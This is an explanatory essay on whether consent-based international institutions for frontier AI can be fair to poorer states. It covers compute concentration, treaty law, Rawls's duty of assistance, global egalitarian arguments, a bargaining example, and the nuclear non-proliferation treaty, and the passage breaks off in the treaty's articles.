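# Consent-based international institutions for frontier AI and distributive fairness among states

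## Unequal gains, unequal risks and what it means for states to consent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build these systems, but people almost everywhere use them or are affected by others' use of them. International governance of frontier AI is the attempt to set common rules for these systems through treaties, agencies, funds and looser agreements between states. Most proposals for it rest on state consent, the rule that an international obligation binds a state only if that state has accepted it. A consent-based institution follows this rule, so it has power over a state only because that state agreed to join. The dispute is whether consent, together with some help for poorer members, is enough to make such an institution fair, or whether fairness also requires continuing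 transfers from the countries that profit most from AI to the rest.

On 23 November 2026 Barbados, an island state of fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the United Nations, though the most powerful systems on the agenda are developed elsewhere. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, as saying that a couple of places may develop the models, "but the risk can travel anywhere". Gill added that many countries cannot even test the models that others make.

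### Where the machines are

Compute is the processing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that companies need to train and run AI systems. The best-known count of which countries have it comes from University of Oxford researchers in 2025, though reports of the count differ slightly. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries have AI data centres. Deloitte, citing the Oxford researchers, reports that 34 countries host any public AI compute and that 24 of them have enough to train models. On either count, about 160 of the UN's 193 members have none. Deloitte expected more countries to gain access during 2026, so the number with compute has probably risen.

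AI compute is more concentrated by ownership than by location. According to the same Oxford study, American and Chinese companies manage 90% of it. Epoch AI, which counts chips by location, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025, based on a sample. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest sites, running or under construction, on Epoch AI's list as of July 2026, and that the United States dominates the rest. The list covers only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so it can't be used to calculate national shares. A chart that Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's database of notable models shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

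*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts a little over 140 data centres of all kinds on the continent, 64 of them in South Africa, and describes African firms and researchers renting capacity in Europe or the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States alone.

The sums required make catching up unlikely for most states. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), five American companies plan to spend more than $750 billion on capital projects in 2026. Argentina's entire economy produced about $681 billion in 2025. Building data centres locally also does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States.

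### Gains, risks and a say

Gains from AI, exposure to its risks, and influence over decisions about it are distributed differently among states, so a single division between AI haves and have-nots does not describe them well.

By the World Bank's estimates, the potential gains from AI are spread much more evenly among countries than data centres are. The press release for its report, reprinted in Cameroon Concord News as *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, says AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing (low- and middle-income) countries, against 18.7% in high-income ones. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in developing countries and 14.2% in rich ones, so on this measure rich countries face the greater risk. The Bank advises poorer countries to adopt and adapt what others have built, which costs far less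 than building it.

Realising those potential gains takes electricity, internet access, data and skills, and nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa still lack reliable power. If adoption stays at its current level, the World Bank expects a much smaller productivity effect in developing countries than in advanced economies. The supply of models is uncertain too. The Bank gives the example of a software developer in São Paulo who writes code with an American system, drafts a report with a French one and builds a crop-disease app on a Chinese one. This kind of work depends on companies continuing to release models that outsiders can download and adapt, and the share of notable new models released this way has been falling since 2020.

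Risk has a different pattern, because it depends on defences as well as exposure. High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which detect and contain cyberattacks. Only six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association in the field, according to a 2024 World Bank count. Gill contrasts 500 teams in rich countries with six in poor ones, which compares teams with countries and makes the contrast look more precise than it is, but its direction is not in doubt. Recent attacks show the consequences. According to the World Bank, hackers used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. In 2022, a ransomware attack that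 did not require advanced AI led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

Influence over decisions is the scarcest of the three. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven rich states, the members of the G7, took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states took part in none. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never before joined any discussion of AI. Chesterman adds that private firms make many of the decisions with the largest effects, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Joining an intergovernmental body gives a state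 no direct control over those decisions.

The risks of frontier AI can cross borders even when its gains do not, mostly because a supplier can withhold the gains. A company can sell access to one country and refuse another, and a government can order it to refuse, as the United States does with some chips. But an attacker in one country can rent or download a model from a second and use it to attack a bank in a third, whose government agreed to none of this. Safety also crosses borders. When a developer repairs a dangerous flaw before release, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the repair, which makes it what economists call a public good.

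The contrast has exceptions, since some gains spread, such as a scientific discovery that anyone may read about, and some risks stay local. Gill, interviewed by the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, warned against looking only at a few laboratories in the United States or China, since harm can arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. Still, the broad asymmetry gives each side something the other wants. Countries without frontier AI need the builders to accept rules, and the builders, if they want rules that work, need many other countries to join, because (as Chesterman notes) companies look for permissive jurisdictions and bad actors can move.

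### How a state consents

The law on how states consent to treaties is old and fairly settled. Most of it is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980. The United States is an unusual but useful example of how consent works. It signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

A state usually becomes bound to carry out a treaty when it ratifies it, not when it signs. Signing shows that a government intends to join, and from then on the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. To ratify, each state follows its own procedure (in the United States, a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a formal treaty) and then delivers a document confirming its consent. The treaty takes effect once it has the number of ratifications its text requires, and only for the states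 that ratified. States that come late can accede, which has the same effect as ratifying. Some agreements bind on signature alone, if the parties intended that.

A treaty creates obligations for a state outside it only if that state accepts them expressly and in writing. If fifty states ratified a treaty limiting the training of frontier models and the United States did not, the limit would not legally bind the United States. A treaty rule can become custom, however, when states in general follow it out of a sense of legal duty, and custom binds even states that never signed the treaty, except those that objected persistently while the custom was forming. A few peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, allow no exceptions. Neither custom nor peremptory norms offer much for frontier AI at present, because there is hardly any settled practice from which custom could develop.

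Joining an institution involves more consent than signing a list of promises, because a member may accept in advance decisions that others will make later. Who can vote on or block those decisions therefore matters as much as who joins. Every member of the United Nations, for example, has agreed to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. The United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto such a decision, so the Council could not impose AI rules on either against its will.

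Treaties also usually bind states rather than companies, so a government that joins must pass laws to control the firms on its territory. Chesterman gives an example from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text of 2024, in which states committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect those rights.

A state can consent to only part of a treaty by attaching a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. It may do this unless the treaty forbids reservations, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does, or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Many treaties also let a state end its consent by withdrawing after a set period of notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty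 implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends a state's future duties under the treaty but not the liabilities it has already incurred.

States disagree about what counts as forced consent. A treaty is void if one state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. At the Vienna conference on the law of treaties, nineteen states, most of them African and Asian, proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that almost any treaty between unequal partners would then be open to challenge. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the conference instead adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration has moral weight but does not make a treaty void, so a threat to stop selling chips to a state would not, on its own, invalidate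 that state's consent to an AI treaty.

A state's bargaining strength depends partly on its outside option, which is what it would have if it did not join. Suppose that, on some rough scale, signing an AI agreement is worth 3 to a poorer state and staying out is worth 2. It signs and gains a little. But if a stronger state first cuts off chips and models that the poorer one already relies on, so that staying out is worth minus 5, the poorer state has reason to sign even an agreement worth minus 4. Its signature is as valid as before, but treaty law leaves open whether it is as fair.

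It also matters who consents. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety* records Guterres describing an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", by which he means the consent of the people affected. Ratification shows that a government agreed, but in a country without free elections it may show little about whether anyone else did.

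### Three models and four questions

Three models of a fair institution recur in the cases that follow. Suppose a treaty requires every member to run an institute for testing AI systems, and one member cannot afford it.

If consent alone determines fairness, the treaty is fair when each state accepted it freely and keeps its commitments. The poorer state may bargain for help, but nobody owes it any. It can stay out if the burden is too great.

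**Consent with mutual assistance** adds help that members give one another for a defined purpose. The other members pay for the institute, train its staff and perhaps supply compute. Once the institute works, the reason for the payments ends. John Rawls thought decent societies owe a duty of assistance to societies too poor or disordered to run decent institutions. That duty has a similar stopping point, though it does not depend on membership in any treaty.

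**Global redistribution** means continuing transfers between countries, required by a principle that limits inequality itself. The obligation would remain even if an institute worked and severe poverty ended. If profits from frontier AI kept widening the gap between countries beyond what the principle allows, transfers of money or other resources would have to continue. On most versions of the principle, a state that refused to sign would still have this duty, though someone would need to collect the transfers.

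In practice the models blur. A fund that members renew every few years for a narrow purpose can end up looking like redistribution, and a permanent transfer can be the price of a signature. Four questions help to tell which model an institution actually follows:

1. **Who consents?** This covers which states have joined and which have a vote or a veto, and also whether the firms that build the systems come under the rules. An agreement among a hundred states that build no frontier AI differs a good deal from one that includes the two that do.
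2. **What is shared?** Money, chips, access to models, training and safety information are not interchangeable. A country with access to a model may still be unable to test it, and access can stop overnight.
3. **On what condition?** Help may come with membership, or only to states that accept inspections, or only to political allies. Where a state gets chips or AI systems only if it accepts stated rules, the supply is conditional access, and the outside option decides how free its acceptance was.
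4. **What happens when a powerful state refuses or leaves?** The law lets it do both. The answer depends on whether the remaining members can still pay for what they promised, and on whether they can make staying out expensive, for instance by restricting trade with outsiders.

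## Assistance or redistribution as the duty between states

A state that refuses to sign an AI treaty has no legal duty under it, but it may still have moral duties to the countries that the treaty would have helped. Philosophers have disagreed about such duties since the 1970s, and most start from the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that justice allows inequalities of income, wealth and other basic goods within a society only if they benefit its worst-off members. He called this the difference principle and applied it only inside a state. Many readers thought that a liberal who objects to inherited privilege should also object to the privilege of being born in a rich country. Rawls's eventual answer is the main source for the view that rich countries owe poorer ones help only up to a certain point.

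### Peoples and the rules they would accept

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, writes about peoples rather than states. A people has a government and its own interests, but it also recognises other peoples as equals and keeps to fair terms even when it could gain by breaking them. Rawls calls liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered". Liberal peoples are reasonably just constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they do not attack others, they honour human rights, and their governments consult the groups that make up the society. Societies that are not well-ordered include outlaw states, which refuse to follow reasonable rules; benevolent absolutisms, which respect human rights but give their members no real part in politics; and burdened societies, whose history, poverty or weak institutions keep them from becoming well-ordered.

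Rawls derives rules for relations between peoples from a thought experiment. Representatives of well-ordered peoples meet to choose the rules without knowing how large or rich their own peoples are, so none can favour their own. Rawls argues that they would agree to eight principles: peoples are free and independent; they keep their treaties; they are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them; they do not intervene in one another's affairs; they fight only in self-defence; they honour human rights; they respect limits on the conduct of war; and they assist peoples whose conditions prevent a just or decent political order. Rawls took most of this list from existing international law, and the third principle is close to the rule of state consent. He admitted that the eighth, the duty of assistance, was "especially controversial".

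The list contains nothing like the difference principle because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), the representatives know that their own peoples already have enough to run good institutions and need no more than that.

Rawls expects peoples to set up joint organisations, and an AI agency would be one of these in his scheme. His examples are a trade body, a cooperative bank and a confederation that resembles an idealised United Nations. Larger peoples would pay more into them and get proportionately more back. He says peoples must correct any "unjustified distributive effects" these organisations have, and explains in a footnote that market dealings do not stay fair from one generation to the next unless someone maintains fair background conditions. He also assumes that the wealthier economies will not monopolise the market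 or act as a cartel.

That assumption is hard to apply to frontier AI, where companies from two countries manage most of the compute. Rawls's text therefore gives a poorer state a narrow basis for demanding that an AI agency's effects be fair. Kamminga (2018) points out in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance* that Rawls gives no baseline for telling a justified effect from an unjustified one. Rawls also leaves correcting unjustified effects to the duty of assistance, so he may have meant only effects bad enough to make a people a burdened society again.

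### A duty with a stopping point

The duty of assistance requires well-ordered peoples to help burdened societies until they can manage their own affairs and join the others as equals. The duty ends once a society reaches that point, even if it is still fairly poor.

The help need not be mostly money. Rawls believed that a country's wealth depends chiefly on its political culture, meaning its institutions, its civic habits and the honesty and industriousness of its people. He pointed to Japan, which prospered with few natural resources, and to Argentina, which struggled with many. He also cited the economist Amartya Sen, who studied famines in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh and found that food production had not fallen far enough to cause famine under a government that cared to prevent it. Rawls therefore thought that "throwing funds" at a burdened society was usually a mistake,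 though money is often essential. He put more hope in advice and in insisting on human rights, especially those of women.

Rawls uses two examples to argue against going further than assistance. In the first, two countries with liberal or decent governments start with equal wealth and equal populations. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a pastoral, leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. In the second example, both countries start with rapid population growth and both give women equal justice. In one, women flourish in work and politics, population growth falls to zero and wealth rises. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that keep the birth rate high, and the first country again ends up twice as rich. A global egalitarian principle with no stopping point would tax the richer country to benefit the poorer one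 for as long as the gap lasted, which Rawls finds unacceptable.

Most readers will probably share his reaction, at least to the saving example. But Rawls built both examples so that only free choice could explain the gap. The countries start level, neither harms the other, and nobody else writes the rules under which they trade. Countries without AI data centres did not usually choose leisure over building them, and for most states the sums are too large for higher saving to close the gap. Rawls's argument also faces a difficulty on his own terms, because he counts as decent some peoples whose governments consult their citizens without being democratic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people there may end up poor through policies they had no part in choosing. The same is true of children born after the choice, in any country.

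Rawls thought that inequality between peoples could be harmful. He considered three reasons for objecting to inequality within a society and asked whether each also applies between peoples. First, inequality can go with hardship, but the duty of assistance deals with that. Second, it can make people feel inferior, but he thought such feelings unjustified once each people has its own decent government and decides for itself how much wealth matters. Third, it can corrupt political processes. Between peoples, he thought, equal representation in the thought experiment secures fairness, and real organisations must then meet that standard. The third reason bears most on AI. If a gap in wealth or technology grew so wide that poorer countries could no longer negotiate treaties as equals, a follower of Rawls would have grounds for narrowing it in order to protect equal standing, not to equalise incomes.

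Rawls conceded that the appeal of a global egalitarian principle is "understandable" in the world as it is, with its extreme injustice and poverty. If such a principle had its own target and cut-off, he thought, its difference from his duty of assistance might come down to taxation and administration. Rawls and the global egalitarians could therefore ask for much the same payments to today's poorest countries for a long time, though they disagree about what should happen afterwards.

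### Interdependence, imposed rules and the luck of birthplace

Charles Beitz's *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) gives two arguments for going further. The simpler one concerns natural resources. Even if countries did not trade, some would have rich land and minerals and others very little, and nobody deserves the place where they were born. Beitz therefore proposed redistributing resources to give every society a fair chance of building just institutions and meeting basic needs. Rawls replied that political culture matters more than resources, which, if true, weakens the argument considerably.

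It does not affect Beitz's other argument. Rawls applied the difference principle within a state because a society is a scheme of cooperation whose main institutions determine who gets what. Beitz replied that trade, investment and international rules now do something similar across the world. If cooperation crosses borders, he argued, then borders "do not mark the limits of social obligation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He concluded that representatives choosing principles should not know their nationality, and that the difference principle should apply to everyone. The philosopher Brian Barry objected that trade alone is not enough to justify this. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistory, and the spice trade did not turn East and West into one society. His objection is good against trade alone, but it is weaker where a few governments and firms set the terms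 on which everyone else can trade, a case that Thomas Pogge took up.

Pogge's early position was close to Beitz's. In 1989 he wrote that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* compares two approaches. One can settle justice within each society and then hold a second session between societies, as Rawls does, or one can start from a single global session. Pogge's later and better-known argument does not depend on either approach. International rules let whoever controls a territory sell its resources and borrow in its name, even if they took power in a coup and however they treat the population. These rules reward repression, rich countries uphold them and buy the resources, and the population stays poor. On Pogge's account, rich countries are therefore harming the poor as well as failing to help them, and even people sceptical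 of foreign aid usually accept a duty not to harm. *"Assisting" the Global Poor* (Pogge 2004) concludes that it is a serious error to treat the matter as a question of how much of our wealth to give away.

Most of Pogge's critics agree that global poverty is unjust but doubt his account of its cause. Mathias Risse argues that nearly everyone in history was desperately poor, so contact with rich countries may have left the poor better off than no contact would have. Alan Patten says that Pogge compares the present with a just world, and that failing to bring about justice is not the same as causing poverty. Joshua Cohen adds that geography, resources and political culture also shape a country's fortunes. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with a feasible set of rules that would not foreseeably leave so many people without their basic rights. Whether the current rules harm the poor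 thus depends on what they are compared with.

Simon Caney's argument does not depend on societies sharing rules or a history. He imagines two societies, one prosperous and one extremely poor, that know of each other but have had no dealings. A person in the prosperous society gets far more than a person in the poor one with the same ability, effort and needs. Caney finds nothing that entitles her to more, only luck. If luck in birthplace is unfair, it is unfair even between societies that have no trade agreement.

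Michael Blake's reply is the best-known test of this view. Blake imagines that the world has become fully just and the lost island of Atlantis then rises from the sea, where everyone owns a few diamonds and is richer than the average person elsewhere. On Caney's view, the Atlanteans must share their diamonds, and a just world has become unjust merely because its people learned that others were better off. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. However, Caney's poor society is destitute, so one can object to its situation out of concern for need, without caring about equality, while in Blake's story nobody need be badly off. If Caney's poorer society were comfortable, the sense of unfairness would fade for many people, though not for all. His example therefore supports a claim to a decent life more firmly than a claim to an equal one.

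### The problem of grounding

The objection so far has been that Rawls's duty of assistance requires too little. Kamminga argues that Rawls has not justified even this duty. In the thought experiment, the representatives speak only for well-ordered peoples. It makes sense for them to promise one another help in a famine, but it is unclear why they would promise to help societies that are not represented and have never had decent institutions. Pogge and Darrell Moellendorf had already raised this question, and Kamminga thinks no defender of Rawls has answered it.

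David Reidy tried to justify the duty of assistance as insurance. Any people might one day collapse into a burdened society, so each would rationally agree to cover the others, and this cover would then extend to societies that are already burdened. Kamminga replies that such a collapse is hardly possible in a world of well-ordered peoples who can rely on each other. Reidy would also exclude societies that clearly ruined themselves, while Rawls's duty covers them. And on the insurance account the duty grows stronger as rich peoples feel less safe, which seems the wrong reason for it. Rawls himself compares assistance to the duty to save for later generations until just institutions exist. But that duty holds between parents and descendants within one people, so it gives little support for a duty to strangers. Kamminga concludes that within Rawls's theory peoples have at most a right to assist,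 together with a duty to repair particular wrongs they have done.

The criticism seems right about the derivation, but rich countries may still have a duty to help the very poor, since one can base that duty on human rights instead of Rawls's thought experiment. The criticism matters more here as a warning about mutual assistance. Members who insure each other have a reason to help one another, but that reason does not extend to states that never joined, and the states least able to join may need help most.

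Beitz suggested that the duty could also rest on the idea that a world without burdened societies would be more peaceful, but he doubted this because burdened societies pose little threat. AI weakens his objection somewhat, since attackers can work through a country whose computers nobody defends, and a rich state then gains from paying for that country's defences. But a state acting from this kind of self-interest would fund only what protects it, such as an incident response team, and not a crop-disease app.

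### Why equality might stop at the border

Rawls said little about why the border matters so much, and others have supplied reasons. Thomas Nagel's "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) gives the most severe. Nagel argues that a state makes its citizens obey laws and does so in their name, as if they had made the laws together. That combination entitles a citizen to ask why the law leaves her with less than others. No world authority commands people in their own name, so the question of justice does not arise outside the state. Nagel still thinks that everyone must help to prevent starvation and murder, but he classes this as a humanitarian duty.

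Blake's view is less sweeping. He argues that coercion needs a justification the person coerced could accept, and that egalitarian shares are part of how a state justifies its laws of property, contract and tax to the people who live under them. A Canadian may depend heavily on the American economy, but Canadian law governs her and she has no vote in the United States. Blake allows that the international order can help or damage decent states and must therefore protect them. David Miller starts from nationality, not coercion, and argues that fellow nationals have special obligations to one another, so principles that are right within a nation may be wrong between nations. He still accepts weaker global duties, and thinks that when a state cannot protect its people's rights, the responsibility can pass to others who can.

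Critics of the coercion argument say that the international order is coercive too. Arash Abizadeh notes that states use force at their borders against people who have no vote there. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel give the example of the World Trade Organization. A state may in theory leave it, but in practice leaving means losing access to world markets, and members cannot choose which rules to follow, so Cohen and Sabel call the idea that states are free to opt out almost "facetious". Nagel's picture of voluntary agreements between states does not capture how citizens of member countries live under these rules.

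Yet Cohen and Sabel do not conclude that the difference principle applies to the world. They argue that different relationships bring different duties. Liberal equality holds inside the state, while a body like the World Trade Organization has a duty of inclusion, which means roughly that those who make the rules must give weight to the interests of the people who live under them. This duty requires more than Nagel's humanitarian minimum but less than equal shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that if a trade body forces a harmful development policy on a weak country, the obvious remedy is for it to stop, and nobody needs a principle of distribution to see why. But stopping is not always enough, because a body that controls something essential must still decide how to share it.

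If an international agency controlled access to advanced chips, a state could refuse to join only by giving up the chips, so Cohen and Sabel's view fits such an agency better than Nagel's. Andrea Sangiovanni's view would be narrower. He ties equality to reciprocity among those who together maintain a public good, so members of a joint testing programme might owe each other fair shares in its safety findings without owing anyone a share of the profits from AI.

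Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, agrees with Rawls that a duty with a target and a cut-off is better than a principle of distribution between countries. But he thinks Rawls set the target too low, since a burdened society meets it merely by becoming decent. On this view, rich countries' duty to help would still have an end point but could last much longer than Rawls expected.

### A claim for everyone to benefit

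Much of this debate predates modern AI. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, July 2026) applies it directly to advanced technology. Its Central Claim is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, meaning those likely to transform many parts of life and create enormous value. An opportunity to benefit is not enough to satisfy this claim, which people have whether or not they helped build the technology. The claim does not concern who governs the technology. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would bear the resulting duties.

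Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then give five arguments for sharing as Volvo did, and concede limits to each.

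The first argument is based on human rights. If people need a technology to secure food, health, education or safety, or if it is the best feasible way to secure them, they have a claim to it. States have the main duty to meet this claim, but when they fail, the duty can pass to others who can help, including those who control the technology. The claim ends once people's rights are secure. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think that AI is yet necessary for rights in most of its ordinary uses, but they expect that to change if AI raises the level of health and schooling that a minimally decent life includes.

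A second argument appeals to beneficence, the duty to do good. It requires only that a person who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, not the more demanding theory that everyone must always bring about the best outcome. The duty has no upper limit and covers every kind of benefit. The argument is weakest on cost, because frontier systems are very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, but they accept that some philosophers look at the absolute cost to the giver, and that others doubt whether beneficence is a duty at all.

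The argument from birthplace is a milder form of Caney's. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and neither child earned their position. This argument also sets no upper limit on the duty, and it needs no theory of how the gap arose. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant, however, that one may call the gap unfair and still deny that strangers have a responsibility to close it. One may also ask why the remedy should be technology when money would do, and they answer partly that the money will not be provided.

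Their fourth argument concerns what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded science and the work of people alive now, from teachers to miners. Those who make money from this joint inheritance, they argue, owe something back to it. Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic of Rawls, argued that people who merely receive a public benefit need not pay for it, but AI companies also collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make with it. The argument has difficulty covering everyone, because fishers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands may have contributed nothing traceable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure contributions finely enough to leave people out, or else that everyone owns the earth's resources in common, which is a more contentious premise. Unequal contributions may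 also justify unequal returns.

The last argument holds that the world economy is unjust because its trade rules favour rich producers and it rewards those who seize resources. People with the power to offset these effects therefore have a duty to do so, and control of a transformative technology gives them that power. The objections to Pogge apply here too. The argument depends on a disputed account of what the system does, and philosophers disagree about how demanding global justice is, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present economy fails even the modest standards.

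They claim that the five arguments are strong together. This is convincing in the case of people in severe need, to whom all five apply, but less so in the case of a comfortable person in a middle-income country who had no part in building AI. The argument from rights does not cover her, and the argument from knowledge covers her only with added support. That leaves the arguments from beneficence, birthplace and the world economy, on which philosophers disagree most.

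Even if all five succeed, they require much less than equality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone has a claim to "something significant", but that some people may have a claim to more than others and inventors may deserve a special return. They reject only a moral right to *exclusive* benefit. They leave open how to deliver the benefits, and in some cases ordinary sales would be enough if prices did not exclude people. So a company that sold a useful AI system cheaply in every country might largely meet the claim while the wealth gap between countries grew. In terms of the models above, the claim does not depend on anyone's consent, and most of its grounds have no fixed end, but it sets no limit on inequality.

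### What a signature shows

In an invented example that tests how much consent can show, a frontier state and a poorer state are negotiating an AI agreement. If they sign, the agreement is worth 120 units in total, counting both the gains from AI and the losses avoided, and they can divide this value as they like. If they do not sign, the frontier state still has 80 units and the poorer state has 5, which are their outside options.

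Signing gives the two states 120 in total, 35 more than the 85 they have apart. The frontier state will not accept less than 80, and the poorer state will not accept less than 5. Any division that gives the poorer state between 5 and 40 makes neither worse off, so both could rationally sign. If they split the surplus equally, the poorer state gets 5 plus 17.5, or 22.5, and the frontier state gets 97.5, but a deal that gave the poorer state only 6 would be just as voluntary.

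Now suppose that the poorer state needs 30 to run decent institutions and protect its people. A deal could provide that, since the frontier state would keep 90, but requiring consent does not ensure it, and an equal split of the surplus would give the poorer state less than 30. If the poorer state needs 45, no voluntary deal will provide it, because the frontier state would be left with 75, less than it has without a deal. Rawls's duty would still require the help if 45 is what it takes to reach his target. Even a modest duty of assistance can therefore require more than a powerful state will agree to. Full equality, at 60 each, would leave the frontier state 20 worse off than with no deal. A body that depends on the frontier state's agreement cannot deliver equality, though the state's refusal would not prove that equality is unjust.

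Now suppose that the frontier state allows the release of AI systems that criminals use to attack the poorer state's banks and hospitals, and will restrain them only under an agreement. Staying out is now worth minus 15 to the poorer state, while the agreement is still worth 120 in total and the frontier state can still get 80 alone. The surplus grows to 55, and an equal split gives each state 27.5 of it. The poorer state ends with 12.5 and the frontier state with 107.5, which is 10 more than before. The poorer state now gains 27.5 by signing instead of 17.5, so it may sign more eagerly, yet it is worse off than under the earlier deal because the frontier state harmed it.

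An equal split of the surplus seems fair because both states gain the same amount, but it takes their starting points as given. The table shows how the poorer state's share changes with its starting point when the frontier state's starting point is fixed at 80. The last row uses a starting point of 30, on the assumption that the poorer state would have had this much without an agreement under fairer but feasible international rules.

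| Starting point of the poorer state | Shares that leave neither state below its starting point | Its share when they split the surplus equally |
|---|---|---|
| Minus 15, after the attacks | Minus 15 to 40 | 12.5 |
| 5, before the attacks | 5 to 40 | 22.5 |
| 30, under fairer rules | 30 to 40 | 35 |

A defender of consent can answer the case in the first row by saying that agreement counts only if neither side has wrongfully worsened the other's position. That is reasonable, but it means consent is no longer enough, because someone must also decide what counts as wrongfully worse. Risse's test would compare the poorer state's position with what it would have been if the two states had never dealt with each other. The attacks would fail this test. A frontier state that stopped selling AI systems on which the other had come to rely might pass it, provided that the poorer state ended up no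 worse off than if it had never bought them. Pogge would compare the poorer state's position with what fairer rules would have provided, and on that view even the original 5 may already reflect a wrong. But his measure requires an account of fair rules before the bargaining starts, and states that disagree about justice will disagree about that too.

Keeping the existing distribution as the baseline does not avoid the choice. Pogge makes this point in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* against Nozick, who treated free-market institutions as the natural arrangement and held that people may move to a more egalitarian one only if everyone agrees. Pogge replies that both are possible sets of rules with equal standing, and that each imposes demands on some people. Similarly, much of the frontier state's 80 depends on rules about patents, trade and liability for damage abroad that states could have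 written differently.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) makes a related argument about consent within a single society. He argues that market forces left alone would probably make some people so badly off that they could no longer give meaningful consent to the rules they live under. Nagel would not extend this argument across borders. Rawls goes part of the way in his footnote on background conditions, since he thought that dealings between peoples could also become unfair over time.

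Poorer states can also apply pressure. Suppose a group of them closes its markets to the frontier state until it signs, which reduces the value of staying out from 80 to 70. The most that the poorer state can get then rises to 50, enough to meet a need of 45. The frontier state could make the same complaint, that others had worsened its position to extract a signature. Whether the complaint is justified depends on whether the frontier state had a right to those markets, or to the part of its 80 that came from leaving others to bear the burdens of its AI systems.

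## How the nuclear treaty trades inspections for assistance

In the 1960s, several states without nuclear weapons could have built them in time, which gave them bargaining power with the states that had them. Sweden had already done much of the research. Most gave up that option by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. In exchange, the nuclear powers promised help with peaceful nuclear technology and talks on their own disarmament.

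The exchange grew out of an earlier failure. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants, and the Soviet Union refused. Seven years later President Eisenhower suggested spreading materials and expertise widely among states that would renounce the bomb. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, calls this the "grand bargain" behind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957. The Agency had therefore been giving assistance for a decade before the treaty gave it most of its inspection work.

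### Five articles

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles, five of which contain most of the bargain.

Under Article II, each state without nuclear weapons promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. It may still run reactors and enrich uranium for fuel.

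Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards must cover all the nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory. Suppliers may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless safeguards will apply to the material. The nuclear powers need not accept inspections, though each has volunteered some civilian sites.

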